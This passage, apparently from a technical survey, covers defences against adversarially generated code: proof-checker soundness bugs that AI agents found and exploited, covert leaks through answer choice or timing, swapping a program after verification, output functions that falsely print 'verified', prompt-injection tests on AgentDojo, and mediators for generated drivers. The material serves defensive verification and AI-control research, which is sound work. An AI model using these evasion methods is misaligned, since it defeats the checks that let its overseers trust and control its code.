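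Such gaps can produce false successes without any intent to deceive. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), a bug in older versions of Lean concealed a missing step in at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2. A tool may also be safe only for its intended users. The proof check in *AXLE* (2026), an online service for Lean, can accept a false statement that someone has inserted without the usual checking, and its documentation advises adding a stricter checker for adversarial code. Imported libraries add further assumptions. The Lean Language Reference explains that a check in Lean's editor is meaningful only if the libraries' authors were honest and added no unsound axioms.

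### Bugs in verifiers

A proof's guarantee depends first on its logic. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that for some claims, the logic only has to be consistent. One such claim is "This program never returns a wrong answer", provided a computer can check each answer. If the claim were false, a finite calculation would expose a wrong answer, and a logic that had also proved the claim would contradict itself. No finite calculation refutes "This program always halts", so a consistent logic could in principle prove that an endless loop halts. Total correctness includes halting, so it requires more of the logic than partial correctness does.

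Errors in the software that implements the logic are a much more practical concern. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) found soundness or precision problems in four of six mature tools. Philipp found soundness defects in three proof checkers and five solvers. He also lists three known bugs in the version of Verus he used, each of which lets Verus verify something false.

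Lean's kernel is far smaller than a solver, but it had several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026:

- On 22 July, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced a fix for a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the kernel prove anything, but it did not affect Comparator.
- Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced a fix for another bug, which did affect Comparator.
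- In August, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) listed more. OpenAI had found one using its internal models, and one of its agents had turned that bug into two working exploits. A false proof based on a different bug also passed nanoda, an independently written checker.

In these cases people reported the bugs, and Lean's developers fixed them. But models have now found and exploited such flaws, so it is hard to dismiss an adversarial generator that attacks the checker as a purely theoretical worry.

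Running two independent checkers is still worthwhile because an accidental error is unlikely to fool both, but an adversary can look for a proof that does. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the bug fixed on 28 July, demonstrated such a proof by exploiting that bug together with an unrelated one in nanoda. Philipp's system uses two checkers for most kinds of proof, but models from a single family wrote all the checkers and reviewed the specifications, so the checkers may share mistakes.

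Another approach is to prove the checker itself correct. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reimplements Lean's checker in Lean and verifies parts of it, which uncovered a soundness bug. Lean checked Keel's soundness proof, so trusting Keel still requires some trust in Lean.

Philipp removes the solver from the trusted base by making it produce a certificate, a detailed proof that a much simpler program can check. For 20 Rust packages, his checkers confirmed all 3,726 answers that Verus had received from z3, in about the time Verus itself took. A certificate can still be a valid proof for the wrong problem. Sundance, a recent solver, ignored commands that withdraw earlier assumptions. When given "x = 1", a command to withdraw it, and then "x = 2", it correctly proved that x cannot be both, but the only remaining assumption was "x = 2". The checker therefore has to read the original problem itself instead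 of accepting the solver's version.

The user can see the wrong verdict even when the checker is correct. In one of Philipp's tests, an altered output function, which verification did not cover, printed "verified" for a proof that the checker had rejected. His system now refuses any change to files that contain such code.

### From the proved program to the running one

A proof about source code does not rule out errors that the compiler or runtime library introduces. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, by running it on many generated inputs. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) records a fix for an overflow of this kind in the code that reads files.

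A bug in the runtime can also cause a false proof to be accepted, because Lean's official kernel runs on it. One of the August fixes was for memory corruption that an attacker could have used to prove a false statement. Some Lean proofs also rely on the compiler, because they run compiled code and accept the result as a proof step. Comparator's strict settings forbid this, so the proof doesn't depend on the compiler, although the program that runs still does. A verified compiler such as Leroy's removes much of the remaining risk.

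Finally, the program that runs must be the one the checker accepted. If the generator can still write to the file after acceptance, it can have a correct scanning loop checked and then replace it with a program that deletes files. The release system should therefore store the accepted text where the generator cannot access it, build the program from that copy and record a cryptographic hash of the result. The computer that runs the program can then refuse anything with a different hash. To guard against tampering during the build, Philipp's workflow also has a separate agent rebuild everything from a clean state and compare the binaries bit for bit.

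## Time, leaks and other behaviour the specification leaves out

An exact specification and a sound checker still leave an adversarial generator some freedom, because a proof covers only the behaviour that the semantics records. If the semantics records only the input and the returned value, no specification can distinguish two programs that return the same value for every input, even if one takes an hour longer or changes other data.

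Suppose four programs all return the largest element of every non-empty list, but each also does something else. A checker that tests only the returned number has to accept all four.

| What else the program does | Condition that forbids it | Runs needed to show a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the caller's list | Frame condition | One |
| Wastes a minute if the list contains 7719 | Cost bound | One |
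| Writes one of two permitted log messages, depending on a secret key | Noninterference | Two |
| Takes a different branch depending on a secret key | Constant time | Two |

### Changes to other data

One way to find the largest element is to sort the list and take the last item. If the program sorts a copy, the caller still has [5, 3, 7]. If it sorts the list in place, it still returns 7, but the caller's list is now [3, 5, 7]. If the numbers were scores and a second list held the players' names in the same order, the scores would no longer match the names.

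A frame condition limits what a program may change. Let M be the set of memory locations that the program may change, σ the starting state and τ the final state. Then

> ∀ℓ ∉ M. τ(ℓ) = σ(ℓ)

For the largest-element task, M contains r and the program's own temporary variables. Sorting in place violates the condition because it changes the first location of the list from 5 to 3. In Dafny, a `modifies` clause expresses this condition for arrays and other shared objects.

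The formula compares only the first and last states, so it allows a program to overwrite the list and restore it before returning. Another thread might read the wrong values in the meantime. The formula also doesn't cover anything the model omits, such as files and network connections. To restrict those, the semantics has to record events during the run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a policy that forbids writing to the network after reading a file.

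### Time and memory

Hehner's time variable lets the postcondition include a limit on running time, such as at most 10n + 20 steps for a list of n elements. Memory needs a second counter, which rises when the program allocates memory or calls a function and falls when it frees memory or a call returns. The limit has to apply to the counter's highest value, since a program can free everything before it ends. A limit on stack use could have exposed the verified Djinnlang compressor that crashed on every workload.

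The bound should also hold for each input separately. Clarkson and Schneider distinguish limiting the mean response time within each run from limiting the mean over all runs. Suppose a service answers a million requests in a millisecond each and one request in 1,000 seconds. The mean is only about two milliseconds, but an attacker who knows the slow request can send it repeatedly. Henniger and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write code that is deliberately slow on some inputs, and they want to add simple syntax for performance bounds to Djinnlang.

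An upper bound on running time still lets the generator choose the exact time within that bound. If a program may take up to ten milliseconds and an observer can measure to the nearest millisecond, the program can signal about ten different values through its timing, and which value it signals could depend on a secret.

### Secrecy as a property of two runs

Noninterference means that a secret has no effect on what an observer sees. For a deterministic program S with public input x and secret s, let obs(S, x, s) be everything the observer can see. Then S satisfies noninterference if

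> ∀x, s, s′. obs(S, x, s) = obs(S, x, s′)

In other words, two runs that differ only in the secret must look the same.

No condition on single runs can express this. Suppose the secret is a bit h and the program prints one bit. A program that always prints 0 reveals nothing about h, and neither does one that always prints 1. Written as pairs (h, output), their runs are:

- Always print 0: (0, 0) and (1, 0)
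- Always print 1: (0, 1) and (1, 1)

Any condition on single runs that accepts both programs must allow all four pairs, so it also accepts the program that prints h, whose runs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

Clarkson and Schneider call conditions on a program's whole set of runs hyperproperties. If T is the set of all traces a program can produce, P a trace property and H a hyperproperty, the two kinds of requirement are

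> Trace property: T ⊆ P
>
> Hyperproperty: T ∈ H

A trace property can be checked on each of a program's traces separately, while a hyperproperty is a condition on the whole set of traces. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics for specifying hyperproperties and the methods for checking them.

An ordinary verifier can still prove many hyperproperties by examining a program together with a copy of itself whose variables are renamed. The verifier assumes that both start with the same public values, allows their secrets to differ, and tries to prove that they end with the same public values. Clarkson and Schneider extend the method to requirements that need k runs to reveal a violation, using k copies. For example, a system that splits a secret into k shares must never output all of them across its runs. If it outputs a different share each time, comparing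 fewer than k runs will not reveal the violation.

Full noninterference is too strict when the answer must reveal something about the secret. If the list contains confidential salaries, for example, returning the largest one reveals a salary. A weaker condition requires runs to look the same to an observer for any two lists with the same length and the same largest element, so the observer learns nothing else about the list.

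### Why refinement can destroy secrecy

Refining a system by removing possible outcomes preserves every trace property, because removing traces cannot introduce a forbidden one, but it does not preserve every hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit h. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever h is, so the possible outputs do not depend on the secret. A program that always outputs h refines this system but reveals the secret.

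A program can leak a secret through its choice among correct answers. For example, if a program must return a position of the largest element in [7, 3, 7], positions 0 and 2 are both correct. A generated program that can read an encryption key could return 0 when the next bit of the key is 0, and 2 when it is 1. After 256 such calls, the generator's owner would have a 256-bit key.

If the specification allows at most m outputs for each request, then k calls can produce at most mᵏ different sequences of outputs. An observer who knows the requests can therefore distinguish at most mᵏ secrets through the outputs, which gives

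> leak through outputs ≤ k · log₂ m bits

If a specification permits two answers for an input, code can leak at most one bit per call through which one it returns. The postcondition "no element exceeds r" permits nearly 2⁶³ answers for the input [5, 3, 7] with signed 64-bit integers, so five calls would be enough to reveal a 256-bit key.

An unambiguous specification has m = 1, so the bound is zero. Two runs on the same permitted input must return the same output, whatever the key is. This assumes the key is not part of the specification's input, since "return the key" is also an unambiguous specification.

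Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement preserves a hyperproperty if every subset of an allowed set of traces is also allowed. One such hyperproperty is observational determinism, which requires a system to look deterministic to anyone who sees only public information. An exact specification imposes this requirement on a program's returned values, but the program can still leak information through its running time or other effects the specification omits.

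### Constant time

The usual defence against timing leaks in cryptography is constant time, which applies noninterference to a record of how the program ran. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2025) calls this record a leakage trace. It contains the address of every memory access and the direction of every branch, but not the values the program reads or writes. A deterministic program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs have identical leakage traces. Such a program may still take longer on longer public inputs.

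The scanning loop that was proved correct earlier is not constant-time if the list elements are secret. On [5, 3, 7], the test a[i] > r is false and then true, but on [7, 3, 5] it is false both times. The lists have the same length and largest element, so the branches leak information beyond the answer. Constant-time code can avoid this by selecting between r and a[i] without branching.

The two-run definition breaks down for nondeterministic programs, because their leakage traces may differ even when all inputs are the same. For example, a compiler may choose where to put a temporary buffer, which changes the recorded memory addresses. Conoly and colleagues use a different definition, which requires a function f that predicts the leakage trace k from public information. For a program that reads a public username u and a secret passphrase s, the condition is

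> ∃f. ∀u, s. k = f(u)

The order of the quantifiers matters because if f could depend on s, f could return the passphrase, and the condition would allow the program to leak it. The same f must work for every run, so the condition relates different runs, even though a proof can examine them one at a time.

Conoly and colleagues represent the choices left to the compiler with an oracle, a function that fixes the result of each one. The specification can then define which secrets may influence which choices. They verified cryptographic routines in Bedrock2, a C-like language, and proved that its compiler preserves the required secrecy down to RISC-V machine code. Their theorems cover only programs that terminate, and they left proofs about the processor for future work.

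An ordinary compiler offers no such guarantee. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* notes that most programming languages give programmers no way to require constant-time execution. An optimiser may therefore turn a branch-free selection back into a branch. According to Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025), a 2024 ETH Zürich study of eight cryptographic libraries ran 44,604 experiments and found vulnerabilities that compilers had introduced. To prevent this, programmers write assembly code, disguise selections as bit operations or turn off optimisation.

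Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a less awkward remedy. The security company wrote patches to add an operation called `__builtin_ct_select` to LLVM, a widely used compiler framework. The operation selects one of two values and stops the compiler from replacing the selection with a branch. The patches were under review in December 2025, and Alexandre (2026), in *[ConstantTime] Native ct.select support for ARM64*, was still revising one of them in May 2026.

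This operation protects only the selections that use it. An adversarial generator can use it everywhere a reviewer is likely to look and put an ordinary branch on the key elsewhere. The checker therefore has to prove the constant-time property for the whole program.

Modern processors start executing instructions before the outcome of a branch is known, and Spectre attacks exploit this to extract secrets. Speculative constant time extends the constant-time property to these instructions. Arranz Olmos and co-authors give examples of programs that are speculative constant time in source code but not after compilation with GCC or with Jasmin, a language for cryptography. They patched Jasmin's type checker for speculative constant time and report that all existing cryptographic code in Jasmin needs only minor changes.

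### The argument for free protection against subversion

It's hard to be sure that a list of possible attacks is complete. Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist at MIT and one of the authors of the constant-time work above, argues that for code injection no list is necessary. In a code-injection attack, someone tricks a running system into executing code of their own. His essay *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026) argues as follows:

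1. The specification forbids at least one behaviour that the programming language can express. Call it BAD.
2. If attackers could inject and run any code they liked, they could make the system do BAD.
3. The system would then violate its specification.
4. A valid proof shows that this cannot happen, so no such attack exists.

Chlipala's example is a service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require correct sums, or only that every output is positive. Proving either would rule out an attacker taking full control, because such an attacker could make the service return zero. Chlipala (2018) made an earlier version of the argument in *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs*, using a program that finds shortest paths. Even a proof that the program returns only vertices from the input graph would rule out a buffer overflow that lets an attacker take control.

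According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, the operating-system kernel's proof of functional correctness also rules out buffer overflows, null-pointer errors and several other kinds of bug, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

The argument is convincing when an outsider attacks a program whose author was honest. A hostile author can put harmful behaviour in the program from the start, without injecting anything, and keep it within the specification. Chlipala gives the example of a shopping agent with a bug that makes it repeat the last order endlessly. Even a simple rule against exceeding the user's credit limit would exclude this bug. But a hostile author could write an agent that buys overpriced goods from the author's own shop and stays just below the limit.

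The second step also assumes that injected code would give the attacker full control. Suppose a generator writes the adding service so that it runs any code it finds in a request, returns the result if it is positive, and otherwise returns 1. The service satisfies the weaker specification because every output is positive. But the injected code can use the machine's processor for the attacker's work, or read a secret and encode it in positive numbers. Requiring correct sums would stop the code from leaking secrets through the outputs but would not limit what else it does.

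The argument also covers only inputs that satisfy the precondition and injection routes included in the model. A proof about source code doesn't cover the runtime library or the processor, so Chlipala recommends proofs that cover both software and hardware.

Chlipala acknowledges that specifications can overlook timing leaks. Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks made public in 2018, extracted secrets through timing without violating any requirement on a program's results. He proposed that program semantics should attach a time to every observable action. Specifications could then restrict timing, but somebody would still have to write the restriction.

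### Keeping secrets from the generated code

If a generated component has no access to a secret, directly or through other programs, it cannot reveal the secret through its output, its timing or any other effect. Denying access is stronger than adding another clause to the specification because it does not require a complete list of leakage channels. In the largest-element task, the component needs to read its input list but not the user's encryption keys.

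Keeping a key in a trusted library is not enough to protect it if the generated code runs in the same process. Kolosick, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Constant-Time Cryptography*, point out that ordinary constant time depends on all the code in a program. Their example is a cipher in libsodium that copies its key to a temporary buffer. The cipher is constant-time, but if it left the copy in memory, a memory bug in the application could expose the key, so libsodium erases the copy afterwards.

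Kolosick and colleagues define robust constant time, which requires a library to protect its secrets when used by any application in a stated class. One class covers applications written in memory-safe languages, and others allow out-of-bounds reads, arbitrary memory errors or speculative attacks. Their compiler, RobustIsoCrypt, puts secrets in memory that the processor makes accessible only while the trusted library is running.

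The median slowdown ranged from 0.07% to 1.11% across the six kinds of cryptographic operation tested. Some authenticated-encryption algorithms slowed by up to 40%, and one key-exchange algorithm slowed by about 400%. Short messages also slowed by a larger percentage, with a median of 31% for encrypting a single byte, although that was only 143 processor cycles.

This design works when generated code needs the result of a cryptographic operation but not the key. However, if the library decrypts any message it receives, hostile code can use it to decrypt everything without the key. The library's own specification must therefore restrict which requests it accepts.

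Separating programs at the operating-system level has a similar limit. seL4 guarantees that, in a correctly configured system, untrusted code cannot interfere with separate trusted code. But its confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, which people must address by measurement. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* describes mechanisms to block these channels between security domains, but researchers were still working to formalise the correctness of these mechanisms.

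### Tracking secrets in the LLMbda calculus

Some AI agents, such as an assistant that manages a bank account, have to work with secrets. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for such agents. Every value carries a label that can mark it as secret, untrusted, both or neither. The label on a newly computed value records what influenced it, including any conditions that determined which code ran. The program can check a value's label before a sensitive action such as sending an email.

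Conversations with a language model also have labels, and any code the model returns runs under its conversation's label. If the conversation contains a secret, the code can therefore produce only values labelled secret, whatever the model wrote.

Labels are easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, an earlier system that also tracks information flow. In their example, a variable called `rich` starts as true, and the program sets it to false unless the bank balance is high. CaMeL changes a variable's label only in branches that run, so when the balance is high, `rich` stays labelled public even though its value reveals the high balance. LLMbda blocks a comparable leak through conversations by stopping the run if a branch that depends on a secret tries to add a message to a public conversation.

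Their main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs with random results and runs that may not finish. Start the program in two states that look the same to an observer, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of the final results as the observer sees them. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs may never finish. The theorem guarantees that

> ∃ω. μ ≤ ω ∧ ν ≤ ω, where the probabilities in ω add up to at most 1

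The two sets of results could therefore become identical if more of the unfinished runs finished. If every run finishes, μ and ν must already be equal. Otherwise, with d(μ) and d(ν) for the probabilities of not finishing,

> ½ · Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2

For example, if 10% of runs from each starting state fail to finish, the probability of anything the observer might see in the final results differs by at most 0.1.

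The theorem covers every program in the calculus, including agents that generate and run code. It does not assume that the model's answers are sensible or honest, so it also applies to an adversarial generator. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean, and the interpreter that calls the model is part of the verified development. A program can mark untrusted data as trusted, and a second theorem shows that doing so does not weaken the protection of secrets.

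The theorem allows a run to leak information through whether it finishes, which can reveal one bit at a time. Garby and colleagues describe how this leak becomes serious in CaMeL, which runs inside an ordinary Python retry loop that does not track labels. An attacker can make each run stop or continue depending on one bit of a secret, and recover the whole secret over many retries. Running an LLMbda agent inside such a loop could recreate the problem.

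In tests on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks through planted instructions, the agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on halved CaMeL's success rate. The results come from one set of tasks, so they are weak evidence of how useful the agent would be elsewhere. The theorem also covers only the final value and conversation, so an agent can satisfy it and still leak the bank balance by answering a harmless question quickly when the balance is low and slowly when it is high.

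## Checking outputs and effects while the program runs

Generated code can be useful even if nobody has proved it correct, as long as a trusted program checks its output before anything else relies on it. The guarantee is then robust correctness, meaning that it holds no matter which component the trusted program calls.

### A generated sort with a trusted fallback

Suppose a model has written a sorting program C that is supposed to be very fast. For an input list a, the output b must be in ascending order and must be a permutation of a, meaning the same elements with the same number of copies of each. A trusted wrapper runs C, checks the result, and uses an ordinary sorting program, Sort, if anything goes wrong:

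```
c := a;
(b, π) := run C on c in isolation, for at most T seconds;
if Check(a, b, π) then return b else return Sort(a) fi
```

If C crashes, runs out of time or memory, or returns something malformed, the check counts as failed.

Checking that a sorting program's output is in order takes one pass, but checking that it is a permutation of the input is harder. Namjoshi and Zuck explain in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* that doing this from the two lists alone is essentially as hard as sorting. They have the program also return a certificate, a list π that gives each element's original position. For the input [5, 3, 7], the program returns [3, 5, 7] and π = [1, 0, 2], counting positions from 0.

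The check goes through π once, testing for each i that π(i) is a position in the list, that a[π(i)] = b[i], and that no earlier entry used the same position. The output [3, 3, 7] fails because π would have to use position 1 twice. The wrapper must also reject lists of the wrong length and test each position before looking it up, or a hostile certificate could make the checker read outside the list. Namjoshi and Zuck verified their version of this check with the proof assistant Ivy, and it works for every sorting program that supplies π.

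In the proof of the wrapper, the call to C counts as a demonic choice of any b and π, or of no answer at all. With R(a, b) for "b is in order and is a permutation of a", the obligation is

> ∀b, π. (Check(a, b, π) ⇒ R(a, b)) ∧ (¬Check(a, b, π) ⇒ R(a, Sort(a)))

The first part holds if the check is sound, and the second holds if Sort is correct. C does not occur in the formula, so the proof covers every component. The wrapper also terminates, because the time limit stops C, and Check and Sort both finish. It is therefore totally correct for every C, under three assumptions:

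- Isolation: C cannot change a, Check or Sort, cannot affect anything outside, and stops when the wrapper stops it.
- A correct check: Check always finishes, and it accepts only if b really is a sorted permutation of a.
- A correct fallback: Sort is totally correct by itself. C can force the wrapper to use Sort by returning nonsense, so an adversary can reach any bug in it.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) gives two ways to protect the input. The wrapper can keep a private copy, as it does here, or it can prevent the component from changing the original. Binary search needs the second method, because copying a sorted list of a million elements takes far longer than the search's 20 or so steps.

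The wrapper should discard π after the check. For [7, 3, 7], both [1, 0, 2] and [1, 2, 0] are valid certificates, so the choice between them could carry a secret.

### When the check is worth its cost

A merge sort of a million elements takes about 20 million comparisons (a million times log₂ of a million). The order check takes 999,999 comparisons. The permutation check adds a million equality tests, a million range tests and a million marks in a table of used positions. Checking therefore takes several times fewer operations than sorting.

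The wrapper may still not save time. Any sorting program that works by comparing elements needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case for a list of this length, so with the check added, C cannot beat the merge sort by making fewer comparisons. It has to save time in another way, such as by using parallel hardware or the digits of the numbers. An adversarial generator can also make every call slower than Sort alone by supplying a program that uses up the time limit and returns nothing. For the largest-element task, the wrapper saves no time because a trusted scan takes about as long as the check.

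Checking a program's outputs as it runs is useful when finding an answer is much harder than checking it. McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm certifying if it returns an easily checked certificate with every output. They show that without a certificate, checking the answer to a yes-or-no question would be no easier than finding it, because one could find it by trying both "yes" and "no" on the checker.

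| Question | Answer | Certificate | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can two colours mark a network's nodes so that linked nodes always differ? | Yes | The colouring | Looks at both ends of every link |
| | No | A closed loop with an odd number of links | Follows the loop and counts |
| Do the equations Ax = b have a solution? | Yes | The solution x | Substitutes it |
| | No | A vector c with cᵀA = 0 and cᵀb ≠ 0 | Computes two products |
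| Does a word occur in a text? | Yes | Its position | Compares the letters there |
| | No | One mismatched letter for each possible position | Looks at each mismatch |

For x + y = 1 and x + y = 2, the certificate c = (1, −1) means subtracting the second equation from the first, which gives 0 = −1. The user doesn't need to know how anyone found c, or even that such a vector exists for every unsolvable system.

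Checkers can be much shorter than the programs they check. In LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Näher began in 1989, a program that pairs up as many nodes of a network as possible has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The program that tests whether a network can be drawn flat without crossing links has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. Mehlhorn and Näher turned to certificates after releasing an incorrect version of this second program. Short checkers help with generated code because people can read and verify 26 lines even if they could not review the component.

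### Random checks

A checker can also save work by making random choices. McConnell and colleagues begin with casting out nines, an old test for multiplication that compares remainders after division by 9. Suppose a component returns 400 for 17 × 23, when the true product is 391. The factors leave remainders 8 and 5, whose product 40 leaves 4, and 400 also leaves 4, so the wrong answer passes. An adversary who knows the test can always pass it by adding 9 to the right answer.

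Dividing by 7 instead exposes the error, since the factors leave remainders of 3 and 2, whose product is 6, but 400 leaves a remainder of 1. A wrong product passes only if the divisor divides the error exactly, so the wrapper should pick a prime divisor at random from a large range after the component has answered.

The same approach removes the need for π. Deavours implemented a probabilistic checker for sorting that uses hash functions. Another version picks a random number z and tests whether

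> (z − a₁)(z − a₂)…(z − aₙ) = (z − b₁)(z − b₂)…(z − bₙ)

modulo a prime p larger than every element. If b is a permutation of a, the two sides are always equal. Otherwise they are equal for fewer than n of the p possible values of z. For a million elements and a p near 2⁶¹, a wrong list passes with a probability below 5 × 10⁻¹³.

This bound is much stronger than a similar figure from random testing. It holds for every wrong list, including one an adversary designed to pass, because the only randomness is in the wrapper's choice of z. The bound fails if C can predict z.

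*Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed checkers for programs that return no certificate. As McConnell and colleagues describe it, such a checker may call the program P on other inputs. It accepts with high probability if P is correct on every input, and rejects with high probability if P's answer on the input being checked is wrong. If P is correct on that input but wrong on another, the checker may accept or reject.

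The definition treats P as a function whose output depends only on its input. The wrapper therefore has to restart a generated component from the same state before each call. Otherwise, hostile code could adapt its outputs to the checker's earlier calls.

### Problems without a cheap check

When McConnell and colleagues surveyed the field in 2010, some problems had no known efficient certificate. One was deciding whether a network stays connected after losing any two nodes. Known programs could do this in time proportional to the network's size, but producing a certificate took time proportional to the square of the number of nodes. They knew of no certificate for the problem of finding the lowest-weight set of links whose removal splits a network. Part of the usual method for solving that problem does have a certificate, so they suggest checking that part at run time and proving the rest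 correct.

Proofs that no solution exists can be too long to check. If a logical formula is satisfiable, the values that make it true are a short certificate. If it isn't, the certificate is a proof whose steps are easy to check but whose length may grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Certificates that a solution is the best possible can also be too long. The length of a tour through 85,900 cities is easy to add up, but to certify in 2009 that no tour was shorter than the one they had, researchers divided all possible tours into groups and proved a lower bound on the length of the tours in each group.

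A generated component can still be useful for such problems if a weaker guarantee is enough. For example, a wrapper can ensure that a delivery route visits every address and is no longer than the route a trusted program found, without showing that it is the shortest.

A checker for a long-running component may detect a wrong answer immediately or only later. For example, a priority queue stores items and returns the smallest on request. If it holds 3 and 5 and wrongly returns 5, a low-overhead checker records that everything still in the queue should be at least 5, and detects the error when the queue returns 3. McConnell and colleagues show that a checker for this task can do a constant amount of work per operation, on average, if late detection is acceptable. Immediate detection takes about as much work as running a trusted queue. Late detection is good enough if the system can discard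 its results and start again, but not if it has already sent a payment based on the wrong answer.

### A driver that can only propose

Hu and colleagues address effects that nobody can undo, such as overwriting a disk. Their example is a device driver, the program that turns requests from the operating system's kernel into commands for a device. A model writes the driver and rewrites it for each new machine or workload. The driver can only observe some permitted information and propose commands. A fixed, handwritten program called the mediator holds the specification and is the only program that can send commands to the disk.

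For a write, the specification requires the disk location, the length and the source in memory to match the kernel's request. The driver chooses only a slot in the device's command queue, which must be free. A request then goes through five steps:

1. The mediator passes the request to the driver.
2. The driver observes the free slots and memory permissions, and receives a token that it cannot forge. The token identifies the request and the observation and has an expiry time.
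3. The driver proposes a command and returns the token.
4. Under a lock that admits one proposal at a time, the mediator checks the token and compares the command with its own record of the request.
5. If everything matches, the mediator sends the command, reads the actual result from the device and reports it to the kernel.

Suppose the kernel requests a write of eight blocks from memory buffer B, starting at block 100 of the disk. The driver proposes the same write but starting at block 200. Carrying out that write would overwrite whatever blocks 200 through 207 held.

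Several common protections would miss this. Hardware that restricts which memory a device may read would allow it, because B is the right buffer. A monitor that checks only whether commands are safe for the device would also allow it, because 200 is a valid block. Tests would miss it if the driver misbehaves only on requests they don't include. But the mediator compares 200 with 100 and rejects the proposal before the disk receives anything.

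The check uses up the token whether the proposal passes or fails, so the driver cannot replay the token to write twice. The driver can observe again and make a new proposal, but one request produces at most one write unless the system crashes.

### Committed-trace safety

An effect is committed when the mediator performs it. The guarantee that Hu and colleagues want, committed-trace safety, covers every driver C. With M for the mediator, it is

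> ∀C. every sequence of effects that M[C] commits is a prefix of a trace that the specification allows

A prefix is an initial part of a trace, so the guarantee permits a driver to stop halfway or do nothing. One could try to prove the guarantee by induction, starting from the empty sequence, which is a prefix of every trace. If the mediator's record matches the effects so far, and the specification permits the next effect from that point, then the longer sequence is also a prefix. The mediator must then update its record according to the result the device actually returned.

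Hu and colleagues have not carried out such a proof. Their position paper has no formal semantics, machine-checked proof, implementation or measurements. They make the guarantee conditional on a correct specification and interpreter, trusted code for sending commands, a stated account of what a crash can do, and no way to bypass the mediator. The guarantee does not cover timing leaks.

Mediation works only if the mediator can interpret each effect without redoing the component's work. Hu and colleagues give six conditions. The first three depend on the kind of effect, and the other three depend on how the system is built.

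| Condition | What it requires | In the disk example |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility | Each effect shows by itself which operation it belongs to | Reads and writes have different encodings |
| Spec-input observability | The mediator can see everything the specification refers to | It holds the request, the free slots and the memory permissions |
| Correlatability | The mediator can group effects by operation and put them in order | One proposal is one command, and the lock fixes the order |
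| Completeness | Every effect passes through the mediator | The driver cannot reach the device, and the device can use only authorised memory |
| Outcome enumerability | The specification lists every result an effect can have | Success, an error or a partial write |
| Explicit durability | Making data survive a crash is a separate effect | A write counts as durable only after a flush that the device confirms |

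A generated file system shows how the first three can fail. If the mediator sees only writes to disk blocks, it cannot tell from a single write whether the program is creating a directory, deleting one, renaming a file or corrupting the disk. It also cannot check permissions, because the writes do not show which user asked for the change. Writes from different operations also mix. To interpret them, the mediator would have to reconstruct much of the file system.

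Hu and colleagues therefore place the mediator at the interface that the specification describes. For a file system, the mediator checks requests such as "create this directory for this user". To do this, it must keep its own record of all directories and a digest of every file, so it needs far more resources than a mediator for a driver.

### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, because it has to decide from the steps so far. It can enforce "never write to a block that the kernel did not request", but not "eventually serve every request", because stopping a driver that has done nothing does not serve the request.

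Ligatti, Bauer and Walker's edit automata (2005) are monitors that can also suppress or insert actions. The disk mediator suppresses the write to block 200 and lets the driver continue. Inserting an action is harder because the monitor must have a correct one to insert. If a driver issues no command when one is needed, a trusted program has to produce it.

Hu and colleagues therefore exclude availability from their guarantee and recommend a deadline, a budget or a fallback. A deadline limits the wait, and a budget limits how many observations and failed proposals a driver gets, but only a fallback serves the request. For this command, the fallback could be simple, since the request determines everything except the slot and any free slot will do. The mediator should cancel the old token before the fallback runs, so that a late proposal cannot cause a second write.

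If correct commands are this easy to produce, the main reason to use a generated driver is speed, for instance through a better queueing strategy. An adversarial driver can always propose the slowest permitted command. It may also send information through its choice of slot, which with 64 free slots can carry up to six bits per write to anyone who can see the queue. A mediator can prevent both by choosing the slot itself, but then it does part of the work people wanted the generated driver to do.

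### Mediation or proof

Hu and colleagues argue that proof alone fails when effects are irreversible and the generator may be adversarial. They give four reasons: the generator may not supply a proof for each new version, the model of the hardware may be incomplete, the tools between the proof and the machine code may contain errors, and the program that runs may not be the one proved correct.

The first reason is a weak argument about safety, because with guarded release a missing proof causes delay but not a bad write. The last two concern the trusted base, where verified compilers and cryptographic hashes can remove much of the risk. Hu and colleagues concede that a stack verified down to a trusted machine model needs no mediator, but they claim that people rarely have such a stack for native code that a model keeps rewriting.

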